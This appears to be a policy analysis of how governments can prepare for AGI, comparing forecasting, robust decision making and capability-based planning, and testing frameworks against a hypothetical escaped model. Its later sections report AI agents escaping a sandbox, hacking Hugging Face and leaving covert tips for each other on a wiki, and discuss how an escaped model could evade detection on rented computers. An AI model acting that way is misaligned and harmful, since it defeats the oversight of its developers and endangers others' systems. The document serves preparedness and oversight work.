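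The view is still a reasonable guide to employment. A finance ministry could assume that AI will affect tax revenue gradually, and watch wages and hiring for signs that this assumption is wrong. A security ministry can't safely assume the same. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend basing security measures on what AI has been shown to do, and labour policies on its observed effects on the economy. They add that governments need to prepare unemployment insurance and retraining early, because the legislation and administration can take years.

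### Does preparing too little cost more than preparing too much?

Many people argue that governments should plan for early AGI even if they think it is unlikely. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the damage could be enormous. If governments prepare now and AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, they will have hired experts and built monitoring systems sooner than necessary, but both are useful anyway.

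Sarma and colleagues point out that preparing too early does harm that is easy to miss. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hold back open models and discourage research. Nobody can count the products that people never built, so this harm gets less attention than a disaster would.

Suppose a country can spend $10 billion by the end of 2028 on testing AI, monitoring it and planning for emergencies. The programme would prevent $100 billion of the $500 billion in damage that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would cause, so it is worth its cost if the chance of the explosion is above 10%. Erdil and Kokotajlo would both support it, so ministers wouldn't have to decide which of them is right.

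Now suppose the programme comes with licensing rules that also slow down useful AI in 2027 and 2028.

| Output lost each year | Total cost | Break-even probability | Worth it at 20%? | Worth it at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.05% ($15 billion) | $40 billion | 40% | No | Yes |
| 0.25% ($75 billion) | $160 billion | Over 100% | No | No |

A loss of 0.05% would be almost impossible to detect in the growth figures, but it is enough to move Erdil and Kokotajlo from agreement to disagreement. With a loss of 0.25%, the package would not be worth adopting even if the explosion were certain.

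The result also depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If the damage were $50 trillion, the programme would prevent $10 trillion of it, and even the most expensive package would be worth its cost at a probability of 1.6%. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use catastrophic risks in this way to justify almost any precaution. Human extinction would make the problem worse, because a large enough loss outweighs any cost at any probability above zero.

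An early explosion also weakens the argument, because preparations that take three years do little good if it comes in one. If the programme could prevent only $5 billion of damage by then, it would lose money even without hidden costs. The forecasters with the earliest dates therefore have the most reason to prefer measures that a government can put in place within months, such as a duty to report incidents, over slow institutional projects.

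The argument works well for measures that are cheap, quick and useful whenever AGI arrives, but badly for expensive restrictions, which depend on the forecast being roughly right. For decisions that depend on timing, Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on what evidence would change the plan. For example, they say planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off once AI automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic had already reached about a quarter on a similar measure by August 2026.

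## Planning that does not depend on a forecast

Officials can prepare for AGI without settling when it will arrive. They can start with a plan, look for the futures in which it fails, and change it until it works acceptably in most of them. Water agencies and emergency planners have worked this way for years, and in August 2026 a small team applied the method to AI crises. The team's early results suggest that better coordination would help in nearly every crisis, but that stopping a runaway AI system could require almost every response capability the team rated.

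### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for choosing plans when experts cannot agree on probabilities. A robust plan does acceptably well in many plausible futures, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them. One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

Suppose an ambitious AI safety programme would save a country £10 billion if AI progress is fast and cost it £4 billion if progress is slow. A modest programme would save £7 billion if progress is fast and cost £1 billion if it is slow, and doing nothing would save and cost nothing in either case. The regret from a choice is how much worse off it leaves the country than the best choice for that rate of progress. The largest regret is £4 billion for the ambitious programme, £3 billion for the modest one and £10 billion for doing nothing.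 A planner who wants to keep the largest regret as small as possible would choose the modest programme, and doesn't need to know how likely fast progress is.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes planning without a forecast as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts take an existing plan, run a computer model of it under hundreds or thousands of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. In 2007 RAND did this for a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan went at least 20% over its expected cost in about 120 of 200 futures. The high costs came from a combination of less rain, less of it seeping into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water.

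RAND then tested a version in which the agency took the same first steps but checked every five years whether supply was keeping up with demand, and acted if the gap passed a set limit. This change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also included more recycling and storage, which failed in 25. Most of the improvement came from deciding in advance when to change the plan. The agency also won support from customers who doubted climate change, which is encouraging for people who have to plan for AGI with colleagues who don't believe in it.

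The method can also show that a conclusion depends on a single assumption. When Congress debated federal terrorism insurance in 2007, its budget office and the Treasury estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that a future Congress would not compensate uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND tested every level of compensation from zero to full and found that the programme saved money at almost any level above zero.

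Nobody has a model of AI and society as good as the water agency's model of rain and groundwater. People who plan for AI have to judge written scenarios instead, and their judgements are less reliable than computer simulations and much slower to produce.

### Response capabilities from scenarios

Defence planners use capability-based planning when they don't know which war they will have to fight. They consider a range of possible wars and ask what their forces would need to do in each, such as move troops overseas quickly or protect ships from missiles. They then give priority to abilities that many of those wars would require.

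The US Department of Homeland Security applied the idea to disasters in its *Target Capabilities List* (2007). Officials started with 15 scenarios, worked out what tasks people would have to perform in each one, and from those tasks derived 37 response capabilities, including search and rescue, mass care and treating a sudden surge of patients. Each capability came with performance measures, so that an exercise could show whether a state or city had it.

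Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind the list involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. For example, counter-terror investigation and explosive device response each had their own entry. The government later adopted a new list of "core capabilities", but *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matches each of the 37 old entries to a new one, so some of the original emphasis may have survived.

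Like the UK's stockpiles and expert teams, many of the 37 capabilities would still be useful in a disaster that none of the scenarios described. But officials who start from the wrong scenarios will probably miss whatever is specific to a new danger. For instance, the 37 do not include the ability to find and switch off copies of an AI model.

### How the AI pilot worked

Mengesha and colleagues tried to make the bias in their scenarios visible. They picked four classes of threat and chose three yes-or-no questions for each, which gives eight combinations per class. They then looked for a scenario to fit each combination, and took the most severe one if several fitted.

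| Threat class | Questions that separate the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do only a few actors have the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI improved itself? |
| Power concentration | Does someone intend the outcome? Do they have authority to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Do they have authority? Do only a few actors have the AI? |
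| AI and cyberattack | Does someone intend the outcome? Do only a few actors have the AI? Does it act without human approval? |

Four classes could give 32 scenarios. The set has 28 or 29, depending on which part of the paper one reads.

The paper describes each response capability as an action on a target, such as "contain" applied to "computing power". This forces planners to be specific, since "improve AI resilience" would not qualify. The paper lists 65 capabilities and assesses 13 of them, each at the earliest moment in a scenario when a well-meaning government would know it should act and could reach the target.

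Each judgement has five parts. Three of them are gates, with yes (1) or no (0) as the only answers:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable (D): could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it?

The other two are three-point scales. Effectiveness (E) runs from negligible (1) to major (3), and externalities (X), the harm the government's own action causes, run from low (1) to severe (3). Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to human existence.

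A government can then rank the capabilities by whichever rule suits its aims. These are two of the rules:

no-regret score = number of scenarios with A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2, divided by all scenarios

worst-case score = number of scenarios with N = 1, E ≥ 2 and S = 3, divided by all scenarios

One example of how the rules differ is the power to order cloud companies to cut off an AI system. The scenarios and ratings here are invented.

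| Scenario | A | N | E | X | S | No-regret? | Worst-case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-improving model copies itself to servers worldwide | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | No | Yes |
| AI agents sabotage a national payment system | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Officials use AI agents to seize power in a large country | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Terrorists design a pathogen with a model on their own computers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | No | No |
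| Criminals rent AI agents to break into banks | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |

The no-regret score is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%, and the worst-case score is 1 ÷ 5 = 20%. The power fails the no-regret test in the first scenario because shutting down servers worldwide would do severe harm, but it passes the worst-case test, which puts no limit on harm. Mengesha and colleagues also give a looser version of the worst-case rule that counts global catastrophes (S ≥ 2), which would raise the worst-case score to 40%.

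"No-regret" is too generous a label for a score of 60%, since a government that held this power would still find it useless or very harmful in two scenarios out of five. The worst-case score is misleadingly low, because the power is indispensable in the only scenario that threatens human existence. In the pilot, only seven scenarios had a severity of 3, so no capability could score more than about 25% on the worst-case rule.

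### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues compared five rules for ranking policy options, and four gave nearly the same ranking. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top almost every time. If this result holds up, a government could start on both before deciding how much risk it is willing to take.

However, those four rules agree partly because they all count any capability that is at least partly effective, so one that helps a little in many scenarios tends to do well on each. The fifth rule counts only capabilities that change the course of a crisis. Coordination helps in almost every scenario but seldom stops a crisis by itself, so mobilising institutions passed in only 4% of scenarios (about one). Containing AI systems already in use passed in 32% (about nine).

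The findings on loss of control are more worrying because some of those scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had all 12, and each had an independent 90% chance of working when needed, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. Real failures would not be independent, but the calculation shows why a government that fills half its gaps may get much less than half the benefit.

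Improvising would not help much either. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could put together in time was 62% for loss of control, compared with 36% for cyberattack, where existing agencies can do some of the work. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a RAND crisis exercise about a "robot insurgency" also wanted preparations in place before such a crisis, including rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan.

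All these numbers are provisional. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of outside experts. To complete the whole table, one person would have to consider 1,820 combinations (65 capabilities × 28 scenarios) and make up to five judgements for each. Mengesha and colleagues tested language models as extra raters, but say these need checking against experts first.

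More ratings would not remove every problem. Counting all scenarios equally gives more weight to whatever kind of scenario is most common in the set, as happened with terrorism in 2007. Choosing severe scenarios also skews the set. Every scenario fits at least two of the UK government's five futures for 2030, but only 14% fit Slow Burn, the one with the weakest AI. The ratings contain no costs, so a finance ministry could use them to decide which capability to look at first but not how much to spend on it.

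The pilot justifies a full version with outside experts, but it is too small to base a budget on. Allies could share the work because the scenarios come from published sources and contain no secrets. The UK's National Capabilities Assessment would be an obvious place to use the results.

### RAND's strategies for an uncertain transition

Several RAND papers apply similar reasoning to national strategy. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee that AGI was plausible enough to plan for, without saying when it would come. He offered the five problems as a way to check a defence strategy. The last column here applies them to one possible measure, making the software in critical infrastructure much harder to hack.

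| Problem | What could happen | Would more secure software help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | One state suddenly gains a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to strike back | Yes |
| Systemic shifts | AGI changes what makes a country powerful, and those that adopt it best gain most | A little |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI coaches people without training to build dangerous weapons | Yes for malware, no for pathogens |
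| Artificial entities | An AGI acts on its own and resists shutdown | Partly, because it could break into fewer systems |
| Instability | Fear of falling behind leads states to race or attack first | Partly, because a first strike would achieve less |

Secure software helps at least slightly with all five problems, and would be worth having even if AGI never arrived. The crash programme that Mitre warned against is a worse option, since it might help with the first problem but would aggravate the last. Mitre also told RAND that military cyber operators would be sensible to experiment with the most advanced models now, which is cheap and doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

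A country cannot use the checklist to choose its aims. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describe six archetypal strategies, each a simplified version of what a national plan might aim for. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary written by ChatGPT, lists the aims as leading in the technology, spreading it through the economy, dominating global AI networks, keeping AI safe, sharing the benefits among Americans, and sharing them with the world. Mazarr and Agachi finish with several no-regret steps that could form the basis of a fuller strategy. Starting with such steps is practical when politicians disagree about both aims and forecasts, though the aims will eventually compete for the same money.

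Resilience could help even a country that loses the race to AGI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life and argues that countries should aim for the largest benefit net of damage. Suppose the winner of the race gains $100 billion a year from AGI but loses $40 billion a year to accidents. A more careful rival starts two years later, gains the same amount and loses only $10 billion a year. Six years after the winner started, each has a net gain of $360 billion, and the rival then moves ahead. The argument works for accidents that a country can absorb and learn from, but not for one that ends the race.

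*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes resilience as a way to reduce the danger of war. It draws on the Cold War, when each superpower protected enough of its nuclear weapons to survive a surprise attack and hit back, so neither had much to gain from firing first. The paper recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and become quick at countering its enemies' new military uses of AI. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or slow it down. If AGI turns out to be decades away, the country will still have better-protected data centres and a military that responds faster to new threats.

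### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known alternative relies on the threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a counterpart to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. That prospect should deter every state from trying. Rivals could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres.

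Governments can follow this strategy without predicting when superintelligence will arrive, but they must recognise a dangerous project in time, which is almost as difficult. Suppose there are 1,000 large AI projects, 20 of which are real bids for dominance, and spies correctly identify 90% of the real bids but wrongly accuse 5% of the other projects. They would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of the sabotage would hit projects that posed no such threat. Even METR, with access to staff and internal data, needed about 11 weeks to estimate how much faster Anthropic's AI was improving, and a foreign intelligence service would have far less information.

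An essay in AI Frontiers answers critics of this deterrence strategy by arguing that building superintelligence gives states a reason to fight whether or not anyone adopts the strategy. A government that believed its rival was months from unbeatable power might well attack without such a doctrine, but it doesn't follow that governments should prepare for such attacks and announce them in advance. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

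Rideout is the safer policy when intelligence is poor, which it usually will be. The United States wastes some money if it protects a data centre against an attack that never comes, but it may start a war between nuclear powers if it bombs a Chinese data centre because of a false alarm.

### Is a robust plan too weak for the worst case?

Hendrycks and colleagues have an answer to a danger that Rideout handles badly. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog's review of the Rideout paper, argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a missile doesn't improve itself. If a rival's AI kept improving at machine speed, a country that survived the transition might never be able to catch up.

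The same objection applies to robust planning in general. A planner who looks for measures that help in most futures will tend to favour mild ones, such as contact lists and joint exercises, over a drastic measure that matters in only one. If that one future is the catastrophe, the plan will fail where it matters most, despite working in nearly every other future. The pilot gives the objection some support, since the capability that was useful in the most scenarios was decisive in about one.

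Planners need not stop at the measures that help most often. They can adopt those first, because they cost little and are uncontroversial, and then add separate protection against the worst cases. In the pilot, nine of the 13 rated capabilities were already useful in a global catastrophe. Existential scenarios added only four, all for containing computing power, models, AI systems in use and infrastructure. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) makes a related argument that American leaders could see many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but did not plan for the most difficult forms those forces might take and had to improvise.

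This reply is right about the order of steps, but the decision still depends on probability. Containment on that scale would be expensive and could do great harm if used by mistake, so ministers will want to know how likely they are to need it. Robust decision making makes that question easier, because officials work out what someone would have to believe for the measure to be worth its cost. The £10 million shutdown team in the earlier example was worth having at any probability above 0.1%, so officials who disagree widely about the odds could still agree to fund it.

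A superintelligence might be able to defeat every attempt to contain it. In that case, even a government with all 65 capabilities would fail, and only measures taken before anyone built the system could have helped. Mengesha and colleagues study what a government needs once a crisis has begun, so their method cannot show how much to spend on preventing one.

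## One loss-of-control event under each framework

If an unreleased AI model escaped its developer in January 2027, officials would find the danger mentioned in most of their planning documents, but very few instructions for dealing with it. The developer might take more than a week to notice the escape, and some laws might not require the developer to tell anyone. No framework gives a named official the job of switching off computers in several countries. Published plans and exercises fill some of these gaps, mainly by identifying the decisions that officials would face first.

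### The event

Mengesha and colleagues ask who would detect an escaped model, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers officials would need to stop it. A slightly extended version of their example runs as follows:

> In January 2027, an American company's most capable model, which it has not released, is running on rented computers in several countries, outside the company's control. It hasn't hurt anyone so far, and nobody knows how many copies exist.

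| Framework | Was it on the list? | Who would notice? | Who could act? | What follows, and how fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK risk register | Not as an acute risk, though a separate AI register includes loss of control | Not assigned | No lead department named | Nothing specific; general emergency help if services fail |
| UK AI Scenarios 2030 | Yes, in Open Frontier | Not assigned | Each department decides for itself | Nothing, since departments use scenarios before an event |
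| US committee and task force | Perhaps, under "model control" | The developer | Both bodies mainly advise | A warning to the task force, with no known legal deadline |
| China's framework | Yes | Developers and operators | Whoever runs the system | A circuit breaker, at once, if it reaches the rented computers |
| OpenAI's frameworks | Yes, for some internal models | Automated monitoring, staff or users | The company, on its own computers | Output stops within 35 seconds of an order, but not on rented computers |
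| California and New York laws | Yes, but mostly reportable only after harm | The developer | State officials can receive reports and sue | A report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York), or no report |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | The developer | The AI Office can demand information and impose fines | A report within 2 to 15 days, if the law covers an unreleased model |
| Capability-based planning | Yes, as a test case | Officials settle this in advance | Officials settle this in advance | Officials look for gaps before a real event |

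Governments also have general powers, such as search warrants and emergency legislation. No framework in the table explains how officials would use them against a model with copies in several countries.

### Who would notice first

Most of the rows depend on the developer to alert others. OpenAI was slow to do so in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) dates the agents' escape to about 9 July and the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It announced the attack before it learned whose models were responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*.

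Those agents drew attention by attacking a company that was watching its systems. A model that ran on rented computers, with the bills paid, could go unnoticed for much longer. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki for developers to store results and leave tips for later agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reported that four cybersecurity researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but would not say when.

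The cloud company that rents out the computers may have the best chance of noticing an escaped model, but the American and European laws in the table require AI developers to report. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments share more information with everyone involved and track computing resources. These measures would help most if cloud companies also knew what to look for and whom to call.

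Late discovery pushes back the legal deadlines for reporting an incident. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If the developer took nine days to notice an escape, as OpenAI did in July, the state might not receive a report until 24 days after the escape. Under New York's 72-hour limit, the wait would be about 12 days.

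### A listed danger that nobody has to report

California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that only one of the four categories, the one for deceptive models, can apply without actual harm. The company would have to judge whether its missing model fitted that category, and it would have little evidence because it could no longer observe the model. If it did report, the law would require little more than the date and a short summary.

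EU officials have stronger powers. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If a company's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. But a request for documents would not switch off a rented computer either, and lawyers dispute how far the act reaches. Constantin (2026) noted this dispute in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* in October, when the office was reportedly investigating hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

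Informal contact was faster in July. Commission officials said both companies had told them about the hacks before announcing them publicly, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. The AI Office could not yet enforce anything. The US government would depend on similar goodwill because no federal rule requires companies to report incidents involving internal models, as Covino and colleagues note. Planning on goodwill would be unwise, since a company that had lost control of its best model would have more reason to stay quiet than one whose test had gone wrong.

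### What each method leaves out

The methods also give different answers because people use them for different purposes. Officials use a risk register to estimate how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and scenarios to explore what the world might look like. Companies use thresholds to assess what a model can do, while capability-based planners assess what the state can do.

On the first day, the company's answer would probably be the most useful. Responders could learn from its test results whether the missing model was able to break into well-protected networks, which a risk score or a scenario would not show. But the company's thresholds mostly govern what it does with a model it still holds. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal duties, cover models in public use. They cover internal models only "in some cases", for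 risks from models getting around oversight. OpenAI also has a standard plan under which its response teams investigate and contain incidents, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. If the missing model were running on rented computers, those teams would need the cloud company's help.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates on circumstances outside the model, such as what people use it for and where, because researchers still have a limited understanding of how a model's own abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. A model with access to a bank's payment system could do far more damage than the same model on an isolated machine, and a capability rating does not capture that difference.

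Safeguards based on thresholds can hinder the response to an attack. Hugging Face said that restrictions on the leading private models hampered its defenders in July, and it ended the attack with help from an open-weight Chinese model. A company that blocks hacking requests because its model is dangerous may also block people who are trying to stop an attack. Capability-based planners would ask which AI tools the defenders needed and could arrange access in advance.

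Scenarios would help officials interpret the event. In Open Frontier, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, so officials might reasonably handle an escaped model like a serious cyberattack. In Take-Off, one odd incident could be among the few visible signs that the leading AI system is deceiving its developers, and treating it as an isolated fault would be a grave mistake. An official with only a risk score would have no reason to consider which scenario applied.

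A register is still a good way to assign responsibility, because every listed risk has a lead department. Capability-based planners might discover that no official could reach the cloud companies at night, but the Treasury would need a rough estimate of the event's likelihood to decide whether fixing this mattered more than a new flood wall.

China's AI safety framework lists loss of control as a danger but does not set out a chain of command for an emergency. The government has had a unified system for handling emergencies, known as "One Plan, Three Systems", since the early 2000s. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that this system provides a foundation for managing AI risk. If officials connected the framework to this system, China would have people responsible for responding to a loss of control.

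### What exercises add

RAND's "robot insurgency" exercise is close to a rehearsal of the event. Smith and colleagues ran it four times from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council for two hours. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading worldwide.

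The exercise adds the question of who is responsible for the attack, which is missing from the table. Participants would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and tried to prevent further Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. The week of uncertainty was realistic, because Hugging Face waited about ten days to learn whose models had attacked it. A government could spend that time preparing to confront a country and then find that it needs that country's help.

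Participants therefore looked for steps that would be right whoever was responsible. They suggested protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They doubted that the US government could shut down selected systems quickly. One group noted that a rogue AI might have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so even a company that wanted to report an incident might struggle to do so safely.

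All four groups also wanted a back channel to China in place before a crisis. The two governments have since agreed to set one up, but it does not appear to be working yet.

These results are better evidence of what officials would want than of what would work. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations, and 17 were current or former officials. In the second half, the organisers also told everyone that AI was responsible, which real agencies would have to establish for themselves.

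Canada's exercise covered a wider range of futures but included less on an immediate response. In March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a workshop for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. One of its five scenarios involved a superintelligence that nobody could control. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, lists international cooperation to prevent anyone from building such a system as the response, which would not help with a weaker model that had already escaped.

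### When an incident becomes an emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used loss of control as one of three scenarios for examining how well the US government could detect and respond to threats from AI. In October 2025 RAND published an outline for a loss-of-control response plan. Mengesha and colleagues consider that it covers this danger in detail but omits others. The omission would matter little if the emergency were a loss of control.

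Any such plan needs a threshold for starting an emergency response, but Somani and colleagues found no clear one for loss-of-control incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a five-level severity scale. At the top level, corrective measures have failed, the harm is widespread and few options for containment remain. Officials who waited for that level before declaring an emergency would act much too late.

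A better trigger would be whether anyone can stop the model. A UN scientific panel defined loss of control similarly in September, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. By that test, the hypothetical escape would be a manageable incident if cloud companies could find and switch off every copy within an hour, and otherwise an emergency, even if the model hadn't yet harmed anyone.

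Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes preparing responders to contain and neutralise the system, and strengthening infrastructure and institutions to limit the damage if the responders fail.

Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages banks, telecommunications or utilities, according to an October Axios report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. The report said they also considered how to educate Congress after such an event. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises.

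If companies and governments rehearse separately, they may discover during a real event that each expected the other to call the cloud companies. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a British policy institute, which found that governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, not before them. Mengesha and colleagues recommend checking now which AI laboratories, suppliers and foreign regulators would take part in a response. A contact list would only be a start, because 12 of the 13 response capabilities in their pilot, including the ability to contain an AI system, generally needed advance preparation.
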